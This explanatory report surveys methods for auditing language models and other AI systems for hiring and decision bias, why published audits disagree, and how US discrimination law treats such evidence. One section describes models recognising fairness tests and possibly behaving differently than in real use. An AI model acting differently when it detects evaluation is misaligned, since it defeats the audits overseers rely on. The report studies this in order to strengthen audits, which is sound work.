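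Zhou and colleagues extend betting to audits that search as they go. Such an audit can't estimate an average, so they instead test the claim that no sizeable subgroup falls below a performance threshold. The auditor can bet against whichever subgroup looks weakest. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money with any search strategy, so reaching $20 is evidence against the claim however the auditor searched. The same reasoning would work for the claim that a name makes no difference in any subgroup, but rejecting that claim would not show how common the difference is.

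They tried this on a language-model program that extracts social circumstances, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. With the threshold at 83%, their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the weak subgroup in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases.

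Passing a system is harder, because the auditor must set a search budget in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully establish a pass before the auditor has used all of it. Even with the full budget used, weak search strategies often passed simulated systems that had a known failure, so the verdict depends on the quality of the search.

With several groups, an auditor can run a separate series of bets for each. Under a Bonferroni correction for ten groups, at least one series must reach $200 instead of $20. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) instead combines the evidence from all the groups and keeps the $20 target. If all ten groups have reached $2, multiplying them gives $1,024. If one group has $200 and the other nine have 50 cents each, multiplying gives only 39 cents, but the average is $20.45. Multiplying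 therefore works better when many groups show a disparity, and averaging when few do. Multiplying also requires independent results, which groups in the same matched sets don't provide. Both methods can detect that some group differs, but not which one.

### Choosing the most informative queries

BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which Hartmann and colleagues published in January 2026, uses fewer queries by choosing the ones that should most reduce uncertainty about a disparity. It is designed for systems that give scores, and it measures disparity as the difference between two groups in AUC, a measure of how well the system ranks cases. For a toxicity filter, a group's AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment about that group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment about it.

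BAFA works with a fixed pool of cases whose groups and correct answers the auditor already knows:

1. Send the target system a small sample that includes each combination of group and correct answer.
2. Train two small language models, called surrogates, to reproduce the scores received so far to within a set tolerance. Train one to make the disparity as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
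3. Use the surrogates' disparities over the pool as upper and lower bounds, and the midpoint as the estimate.
4. Find the untested cases on which the two surrogates disagree most, and send those to the target system.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bounds are close enough together or the budget runs out.

If one surrogate gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the real score will differ from at least one of them. The next pair of surrogates must also fit that score, so the bounds should move closer together. BAFA also adjusts its choices to keep the mix of groups and correct answers close to that of the pool.

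Hartmann and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a toxicity classifier on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They deliberately biased it by flipping training labels for comments about marginalised groups, which produced an AUC gap of about 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. Its gap between men and women, which they did not introduce, was only 0.02 to 0.045. The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below the target. Stratified sampling draws cases at random from each group in proportion to its size.

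| Dataset | Target error | Stratified sampling | Surrogates with stratified sampling | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the stricter target, BAFA needed about 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and 5 times fewer on Bias in Bios. Most of the saving on CivilComments came from the surrogates, since using them with stratified sampling cut the number of queries from 5,956 to 457. The 41-fold difference is also imprecise because the 95% interval for the 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652.

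The result for GPT-4.1-mini is less useful than it looks because an error of 0.02 is as large as some of the gaps the audit was meant to measure. An auditor could also meet the 0.05 target without sending any queries, by reporting no gap.

Knowing when to stop querying is a bigger problem. Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap, so they could count the queries needed, but a real auditor would have to rely on the bounds. The bounds contained the true gap 95.4% of the time on CivilComments but only 33.3% of the time on Bias in Bios, where the surrogates were much smaller than the target system and built differently. The bounds missed by less than 0.01 on average, but the researchers advise against treating them as a guarantee when the surrogates differ this much from the target.

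BAFA also needs correct answers for the whole pool, which an auditor of hiring or lending decisions rarely has. Training the surrogates repeatedly takes considerable computing power, so the method makes most sense when queries are expensive or limited.

### Sharing queries between auditors

If one auditor tests a lender's software for sex bias and another tests it for race bias, each can reuse the other's results, provided every test application records both attributes. De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, simulated this on three datasets, treating the recorded outcomes as a model's decisions. Collaboration between two auditors reduced the average error in the estimated gap between groups' selection rates by 17.4% to 24.6%.

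Planning the queries together did not always help. The researchers divided people into every combination of the attributes and sent the same number of queries for each. Five two-valued attributes make 32 combinations, so each gets about 3% of the queries, even if one of them contains 20% of the population. With five auditors, the error barely improved or rose, but it kept falling when the auditors chose queries separately and shared the answers afterwards.

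Hospitals and employers often can't share their queries because the queries contain private records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) has each participant share only how many people it tested from each group and how many of them received a favourable decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap in selection rates as pooling the records. Averaging the participants' own gaps can give a very different answer.

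Suppose two employers use the same screening model. The first tests 90 men and 10 women, and the model accepts 80% of each. The second tests 10 men and 90 women, and the model accepts 20% of each. Neither employer sees a gap, but across both tests the model accepts 74 of 100 men and 26 of 100 women. As with the Berkeley admissions figures, the overall gap doesn't establish whether the model is unfair, but neither employer could have discovered that gap from its own results alone.

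Participants who share only counts can cheat easily, because nobody can check the counts against the underlying records. In a simulation with 20 honest participants, adding two who invented their counts made an unfair toxicity classifier look fair. Biswas and colleagues' system, AUDITOPUS, limits how many queries each participant can report per round and gives less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. It doesn't penalise participants for differing from the others, since an honest hospital, for example, may have unusual patients.

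This defence reduced the error by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of participants were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, though models close to the limit remained difficult to judge. These results assume that the dishonest participants don't coordinate with one another and that the company can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary use.

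## Why audits of language models disagree

Audits of language models have reached opposite conclusions about which groups benefit, sometimes for the same model. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced men and people with white names more often. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that it gave higher ratings to women and racial minorities. An, Huang and colleagues found that it scored women above men, and white men above Black men (summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, 2025). Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men.

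The four audits measured different kinds of answers: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score out of 100 and a salary. The model may also have changed between audits, since providers often update a model without changing its name.

### Which groups each audit found favoured

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, from approving a mortgage to issuing a visa. A language model wrote the scenarios. Varying each person's stated age, race and gender produced 9,450 questions, and the researchers then repeated the test with names in place of race and gender. They measured the probability the model assigned to "yes", so the test could detect shifts too small to change a decision.

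Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. An and colleagues instead generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and compared group averages.

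Two later audits varied the test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) checked whether models that seemed fair in simple hiring prompts stayed fair when the prompt described a real employer. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had models assess invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and varied how the models had to answer.

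| Audit | Systems | Answer requested | Groups favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Yes or no | Women, non-binary people and people who were not white; older people did worse |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Rating, 1–5 | Women and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, moderately |
| An and colleagues | 5 models, including GPT-4o | Score, 0–100 | Women in all models; white men over Black men in most |
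| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes or no | Black and female candidates, by up to 12 percentage points |
| Lukk | 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Rating, ranking or dollars | Minorities in ratings; white over Asian claimants in rankings |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models from 2023 to 2026 | Yes or no | GPT-3.5: white names and men. Later models: Black names (up to 3.0 points) and women (up to 5.8), or neither |

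The models in the first three rows are all outdated, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

Audits disagree partly because they compare different groups. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above, and Black men 0.30 below. Averaged over men and women, Black candidates scored only about 0.07 points below white candidates, so an audit that compared only the two races would have found almost no difference. Yet with a cutoff score of 80, the model's bias would have raised Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lowered Black men's by 1.4.

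### Model generation

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of bias changed after 2023. GPT-3.5 was the only model they tested that favoured white names or men. After correction for the number of models, seven of the other 13 favoured Black names and six showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

But GPT-3.5 was also their only model from 2023. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, from the same year, favoured women and people who were not white. Gaebler and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 itself. Newer models also differ a lot from one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had a gap of 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance.

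*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) also found no steady trend across models. The researchers had 12 models invent 10,000 people each, and measured how strongly traits such as ethnicity were associated with traits such as occupation. Newer and larger models were not consistently less stereotyped, and some biases shrank in one release and returned in a later one. These results concern stereotypes in invented people, so they bear only indirectly on hiring decisions.

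A popular explanation for the preference for women and minorities is that developers overcorrected for bias during post-training, the stage in which they adjust a model's behaviour. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the study by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, suggests this explanation. However, neither they nor Gao and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training.

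### Realistic context

Karvonen and Marks began with short prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. They then kept the instruction and added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

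The effect was hard to predict. The gaps in those three models disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the decision, then returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so they substituted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained after they removed it.

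An audit with a bare prompt can therefore miss a bias that appears in use. Part of the change might come from the acceptance rate, because telling the model to be more selective puts different candidates near the cutoff. Karvonen and Marks also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screening tool would normally have.

Context seems to explain the size of the gaps better than their direction. Every bias that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black or female candidates. GPT-3.5 still favoured the same groups when Gaebler and colleagues replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, and also when they added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination rules. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese-style résumés, despite an instruction to disregard name and gender.

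### Explicit and indirect cues

Claude 2.0's preference for people who were not white was smaller when it inferred race from names, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. Staab and colleagues also found weaker effects with names than with explicit labels. So an audit that states each person's race may find a larger gap than one that uses names, even with the same model and decision.

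Other indirect cues can still have large effects. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank greatly when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using different data. Dialect can reverse the direction of the bias. In research that Priest describes, models judged speakers of African American English more harshly.

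This can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Lukk all signalled race through names alone, and each reported a different pattern.

### Rating, ranking and other kinds of answer

Lukk's study is the most direct attempt to explain why the audits disagree. It used 600 appeals built from handwritten templates, with names that suggested four racial groups and two genders. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

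In ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In rankings, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below white claimants. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 places below, which was not clearly different from zero, and there was no effect for Black claimants.

Lukk concludes that the format of an audit can change the direction of bias. But the evidence that the direction reverses for any single group is fairly weak. Only Asian claimants had a statistically significant advantage in one format and a significant disadvantage in the other, and both results were close to the significance threshold. The 95% interval for the rating advantage had a lower bound of 0.005 points.

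Format also can't explain most of the earlier disagreement. Lukk lists six audits that showed models only one person at a time. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, and four found the opposite.

The kind of answer a model is asked for may matter more than the number of people in the prompt, at least for gender. GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 percentage points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit, but estimated salaries $899 higher for men in Keita and colleagues' audit. Lukk cites another study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries. A salary estimate may partly be a forecast of what employers pay, while a decision to interview someone is closer to a recommendation. If so, a model could favour women in interview decisions and men in salary estimates without the audits contradicting each other.

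Keita and colleagues also changed the wording of the résumés, which makes their result harder to compare. When they kept the wording the same, a male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Even the choice of cutoff can change the apparent direction of a disparity. Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real teaching applicants before altering their names. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often. At a cutoff of 3, the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, and the applicants may have differed in qualifications, but reporting only one cutoff would have hidden how much the result depended on it.

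### Order of presentation

When a model compares candidates side by side, their order can affect its choice more than their gender does. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, had three older models choose between two job candidates. When the candidates were a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time.

If both figures come from the same comparisons, with each order used equally often, the model chose the woman about 98% of the time when she was in the position it preferred and 12% of the time when she was in the other. An auditor who always listed the man first could have concluded that the model overwhelmingly favoured men if it preferred the first position, or women if it preferred the second.

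Auditors can keep position from skewing the average comparison by showing every pair of candidates in both orders. But if the position effect is strong, there are still few cases where the name can change the result. Position effects also can't explain disagreements between audits that show one candidate at a time.

### Testing the format explanation in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's pattern extends beyond charitable aid. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They used Morla and colleagues' invented profiles, 12 each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and presented every profile under 40 names. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles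 in sets of four.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of the three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. None of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Their main test asked whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings, relative to white applicants. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

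Ratings showed signs of a small advantage for Black applicants, who scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring, 0.045 points higher in lending and only 0.003 points higher in triage. The hiring and lending differences were about half the size of Lukk's result. The lending difference had a p-value of roughly 0.003, which misses the threshold of about 0.0014 needed for a single result among 36 tests, although it would look convincing if it were the only test.

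Even if the advantage is real, it had little effect on decisions. Shortlisting rates for Black and white job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. In an exploratory rerun of two models with reasoning switched on, the rating advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results rule out only some of what Lukk found. For ratings in hiring, they exclude an advantage above 0.084 points, just below Lukk's 0.09. For rankings, only the hiring data were sufficient to exclude a penalty as large as Lukk's.

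The main test also looked for a reversal in a group for which Lukk had not reported one. The extra ranking data narrowed the estimate for Black applicants, but Lukk found a penalty in rankings for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. For Asian job applicants, the difference between ratings and rankings was −0.02 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.29 to 0.24, which does not rule out a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

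The ranking instructions also differed. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and they suggest that Lukk's pattern may come partly from requiring models to rank claimants in strict order. When they reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models, they got a ranking penalty of 0.064 places for Asian claimants and a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black claimants. Both match the direction of Lukk's results, but neither is clearly different from zero, so they are only weak evidence that something about the appeals produces the pattern.

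An applicant's position in the list affected the rankings at least as clearly as race or gender did. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic difference. The data don't establish that the position effect is larger. The position effect didn't distort the racial comparison, because each group appeared equally often in each position.

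The apparent reversal in the study's rewording experiment came from how the researchers assigned names to applications. They used a repeating cycle, so each application kept getting the same few names. Under the original instructions, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points, and those with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers reassigned the names so that every application got equal numbers from each group, the effect of rewording was within 0.01 points of zero.

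### When models recognise the test

Test recognition, in which the target system identifies a case as a test, threatens an audit's validity. The system may behave differently in a test than in use, so the audit may not measure what it is supposed to measure.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked recognition by showing each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asking what the request was for, once with a list of possible answers and once without. The table covers four kinds of ranking task, each with four applications.

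| What differed between the applications | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, with a list | Called a fairness test, without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and qualifications | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Qualifications, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always recognised the first kind of task, the standard matched comparison, and tied all four applicants every time. Those ties reveal little about bias. The applications had the same content and the instructions allowed equal ranks, so a tie was the correct answer. The ties don't show how the models would choose between two different applicants who were about equally strong, which is the choice an employer usually faces.

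The ties also don't show a hidden racial preference, because the models tied just as often when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Recognition and ties were both near their maximum in these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether one caused the other.

Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 between appeals for help. The typical model split the money equally every time when the appeals differed only in race or gender, but only 3% of the time when they differed only in why the person needed help. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised a bias test, but acknowledges that equal shares may be right when the only difference is irrelevant. Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby comparison makes the second explanation more plausible.

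When Lukk mixed different appeals, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. This supports including less obvious comparisons in audits, though some of the increase may be noise. The figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so it rises with random variation, which equal splits don't have.

The recognition rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the models chose from a list of answers, they called 74% of the sets in the last row fairness tests, even though those sets contained no demographic comparison. The list probably suggested the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also found that questions chosen because they detected recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in others. An auditor should therefore ask the question in more than one way and include cases that are not fairness tests.

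Sending each version of a case separately avoids some of the problem. When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested were given a single application and answered without a list, none of the answers described it as a fairness test. Most of the audits in the first table used this design, so recognition is less likely to explain their results than the results of side-by-side comparisons.

### What a credible audit report includes

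Many of these conflicts are hard to resolve because the audits differ in several ways at once. A reader can judge how far a result applies only if the report includes the following:

- **The system version, dates and settings.** Lukk used dated model versions where providers offered them. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off, but the service for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't allow this, and they reported the exception.
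- **The full prompts and answer formats.** These should include any anti-bias instruction, the cutoff for a favourable decision, and how the auditor varied the order of candidates. Karvonen and Marks got opposite verdicts on the same models by asking for reasoning first.
- **The demographic cues, and whether the system noticed them.** Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check this, so weak recognition of the names could explain some of their small effects.
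- **The test cases, where the auditor can release them.** Tamkin and colleagues published theirs, which let other researchers find mistakes. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes five of the scenarios as defective. In one, a "yes" meant suspending the person's account, although "yes" was supposed to be the favourable answer. Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70 scenarios.
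- **The planned comparisons, and anything added later.** Vohra and Ravikiran reported all 36 planned comparisons and kept five later experiments separate from them.
- **The smallest effect that each comparison could detect.** One figure for the whole audit isn't enough. Vohra and Ravikiran could detect a gap of about 0.5 percentage points in shortlisting, but their triage rankings were much less sensitive.
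- **The results for planted disparities, including any the audit missed.** The report should say where the auditor planted them. Vohra and Ravikiran used only the triage rankings, and couldn't clearly distinguish the two smallest disparities from zero.
- **What the auditor did not test.** This includes groups, cues, formats and stages of the process. Zhao and Wei recommend matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it, so that a good result on single applications doesn't become a claim about a whole recruitment system.

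The conclusion should be equally specific. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking result for Black job applicants supports the conclusion that, across 12 invented job profiles, with short prompts and ties allowed, five named models probably ranked applicants with Black names no more than 0.052 places lower than those with white names. That conclusion doesn't cover Asian applicants, other cues such as dialect, or any employer's screening software.

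## What a test result proves in a discrimination claim

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. An audit can provide strong evidence of the first but almost none of the second. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both kinds on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability discrimination, and discrimination in credit.

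### Disparate treatment and the matched pair

Employers rarely admit to discriminating, so courts often rely on indirect evidence. In McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for weighing it:

1. The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group, applied and were qualified, and that the employer rejected them and kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
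2. The employer offers a legitimate reason for the rejection. It has to produce some evidence for this reason but does not have to prove it.
3. The applicant shows that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination.

The burden of persuading the court stays with the applicant throughout the case. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs from majority groups must meet the same requirements as other plaintiffs. A white man could therefore use as evidence an audit like those in which models favoured women and Black candidates.

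Matched pairs suit discrimination claims because the usual test of causation, as the Supreme Court described it in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. An applicant rejected by the tutoring company iTutorGroup ran such a test by hand. She sent the same application with a more recent birth date and was offered an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII and the age discrimination law, sued in 2022, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000.

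That software followed a fixed rule, so one pair was nearly enough. A language model's answers vary, which makes it harder to prove what happened to a particular person. Suppose a model approves an application 60% of the time under one name and 50% of the time under the applicant's own. Of every 100 such applicants, it rejects 50, and it would have rejected only 40 under the other name. At least ten of the 50 were rejected because of the name, but nobody can tell which ones. An applicant who had to prove that the name probably caused their own rejection could fail on these figures.

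Since 1991, an applicant has been able to win a Title VII claim by showing only that race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also mattered. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or order it to hire the applicant.

The most direct evidence would come from rerunning the applicant's own file under several names, with the model version and settings that the employer used at the time. The vendor may be the only one who still has these, so the applicant might need a court order to get them. Federal courts require expert evidence to rest on reliable methods, and one factor they consider is a method's error rate. An auditor who has measured the noise floor and recovered planted disparities can give the court evidence of that rate.

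### Whether a reaction to a name shows intent

Disparate treatment claims have traditionally depended on motive, which a program does not have. In Teamsters v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court called proof of a discriminatory motive critical but added that a court can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment alone. The Court has not decided whether a language model's response to a name is enough to support that inference.

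Two older cases suggest that it could count as disparate treatment when an employer's software marks down applicants because of their sex, even if nobody meant any harm. In Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), a pension plan charged women more because women live longer on average. The generalisation was accurate, but the Supreme Court still held that the plan discriminated against individual women. In Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The company said it was protecting their future children, but the Court held that a good motive did not make the policy neutral.

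However, both of those employers had written a rule that mentioned sex. A language model has no such rule, and a name suggests class, age and citizenship as well as race, so the model may be responding to something other than race. Evidence that the effect holds across many names, including names with similar perceived class, would answer that objection. The employer may also not know that the model responds to names, but this objection becomes weaker once the employer has received an audit showing the effect and keeps using the model. Even then, a court might require more than knowledge. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that foreseeing a policy's effect on women is different from adopting the policy because of that effect. The comparison with a program that responds to a woman's name is loose,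 though, because the veterans' preference didn't depend on anyone's sex.

### Disparate impact and real applicants

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on general tests for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance, and both excluded Black workers more often than white workers. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Court ruled for the workers because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

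Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991:

1. The applicant demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by demonstrating that an alternative practice would cause less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

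In the statute, to "demonstrate" means to prove, so the employer's burden at the second step is much heavier than in a treatment case. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the applicant may challenge the whole process as one practice. Applicants might rely on this exception when a model combines hundreds of features.

A matched set usually can't satisfy the first step. The program in the earlier example, which rejects every résumé with an employment gap, had a flip rate of zero but an impact ratio of 0.60 among real applicants. An impact claim needs the impact ratio, which is calculated from the selection rates of people who actually applied.

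Causation is easier to test when software makes the decision. An auditor with access to the program can rerun the same real applications with one feature switched off and see how much of the gap between groups disappears, which is impossible with a human recruiter. The auditor can also test a modified version of the program. If the modified version selects equally capable people with a smaller gap, the applicant has evidence for the third step of the claim, that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

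| Evidence | In a treatment claim | In an impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| A few flips that a search found | Shows that the program can respond to the cue | Almost no weight |
| A repeatable gap across many names in matched sets | Strong evidence that the cue affects decisions | Weak, because the applicants are artificial |
| The plaintiff's own application, rerun under other names | The most direct evidence | Little weight |
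| Selection rates of real applicants | Can support a claim of a discriminatory pattern | The usual starting point |
| Real applications, rerun with one feature removed | Little weight, unless the feature signals group membership | Shows which practice caused the gap |

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The figure does not appear in Title VII, and courts do not have to follow it.

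Two hypothetical employers show why the ratio is unreliable on its own. The p-values come from an ordinary test for the difference between two rates.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.005 |

The first employer fails the rule, although chance could easily explain the gap. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.04. With the same rates and 200 applicants in each group, the p-value would fall to about 0.015. The second employer passes comfortably, but its gap of 200 fewer people selected from group B is unlikely to be due to chance.

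Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Courts often look at statistical significance directly. In Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court indicated that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), nearly all police officers of every race passed a drug test, but Black officers failed slightly more often. A federal appeals court accepted this as a disparate impact because the gap was statistically significant, even though the ratio of pass rates was close to 1. With enough applicants, however, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so a court also needs to know the size of the gap.

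The p-values in the table also assume that the groups contain different people. If the first row came from 100 matched pairs and all 12 flips favoured group A, the p-value would be about 0.0005. The ratio would still be 0.75, but the result would be evidence that the program responds to the cue, which is relevant to a treatment claim.

### The federal changes of 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, explains the reasoning in a formal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected disparate-impact liability in April 2025.

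The office's main argument is that an employer that may be liable for a gap between groups has a reason to close it by taking race into account, and nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others. Its example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment.

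The office does not conclude that impact claims must disappear. It reads Title VII as allowing them only as a way to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- The employer needs to show only that the practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. Courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related.
- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
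- The applicant must also prove that an alternative would be equally effective and cause less disparity.

The office also objects to the guidelines' requirement for validation studies, which are meant to show that a selection method predicts or reflects job performance. The guidelines list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

Griggs is the biggest obstacle to this reading, because the workers won despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious in that case. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. This history explains why the Court might have suspected the company, but the Court did not make suspicion part of the legal standard.

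The 1991 statute creates two further difficulties for the office. It requires the employer to prove that a practice is job-related, whereas the office would presume that common selection methods are. The office also relies on Wards Cove v. Atonio, decided on June 5, 1989, for the rule that an alternative must match the original practice on cost as well as effectiveness, but Congress instructed courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989. In the office's favour, Wards Cove took that rule from a 1988 opinion that four justices had joined.

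The office's best support is Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited liability under one section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. If the Court extends that approach to employment, the office's reading could become the law. Until then, the office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges.

The EEOC has started to act on this view. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has said that rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era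 conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the EEOC also voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

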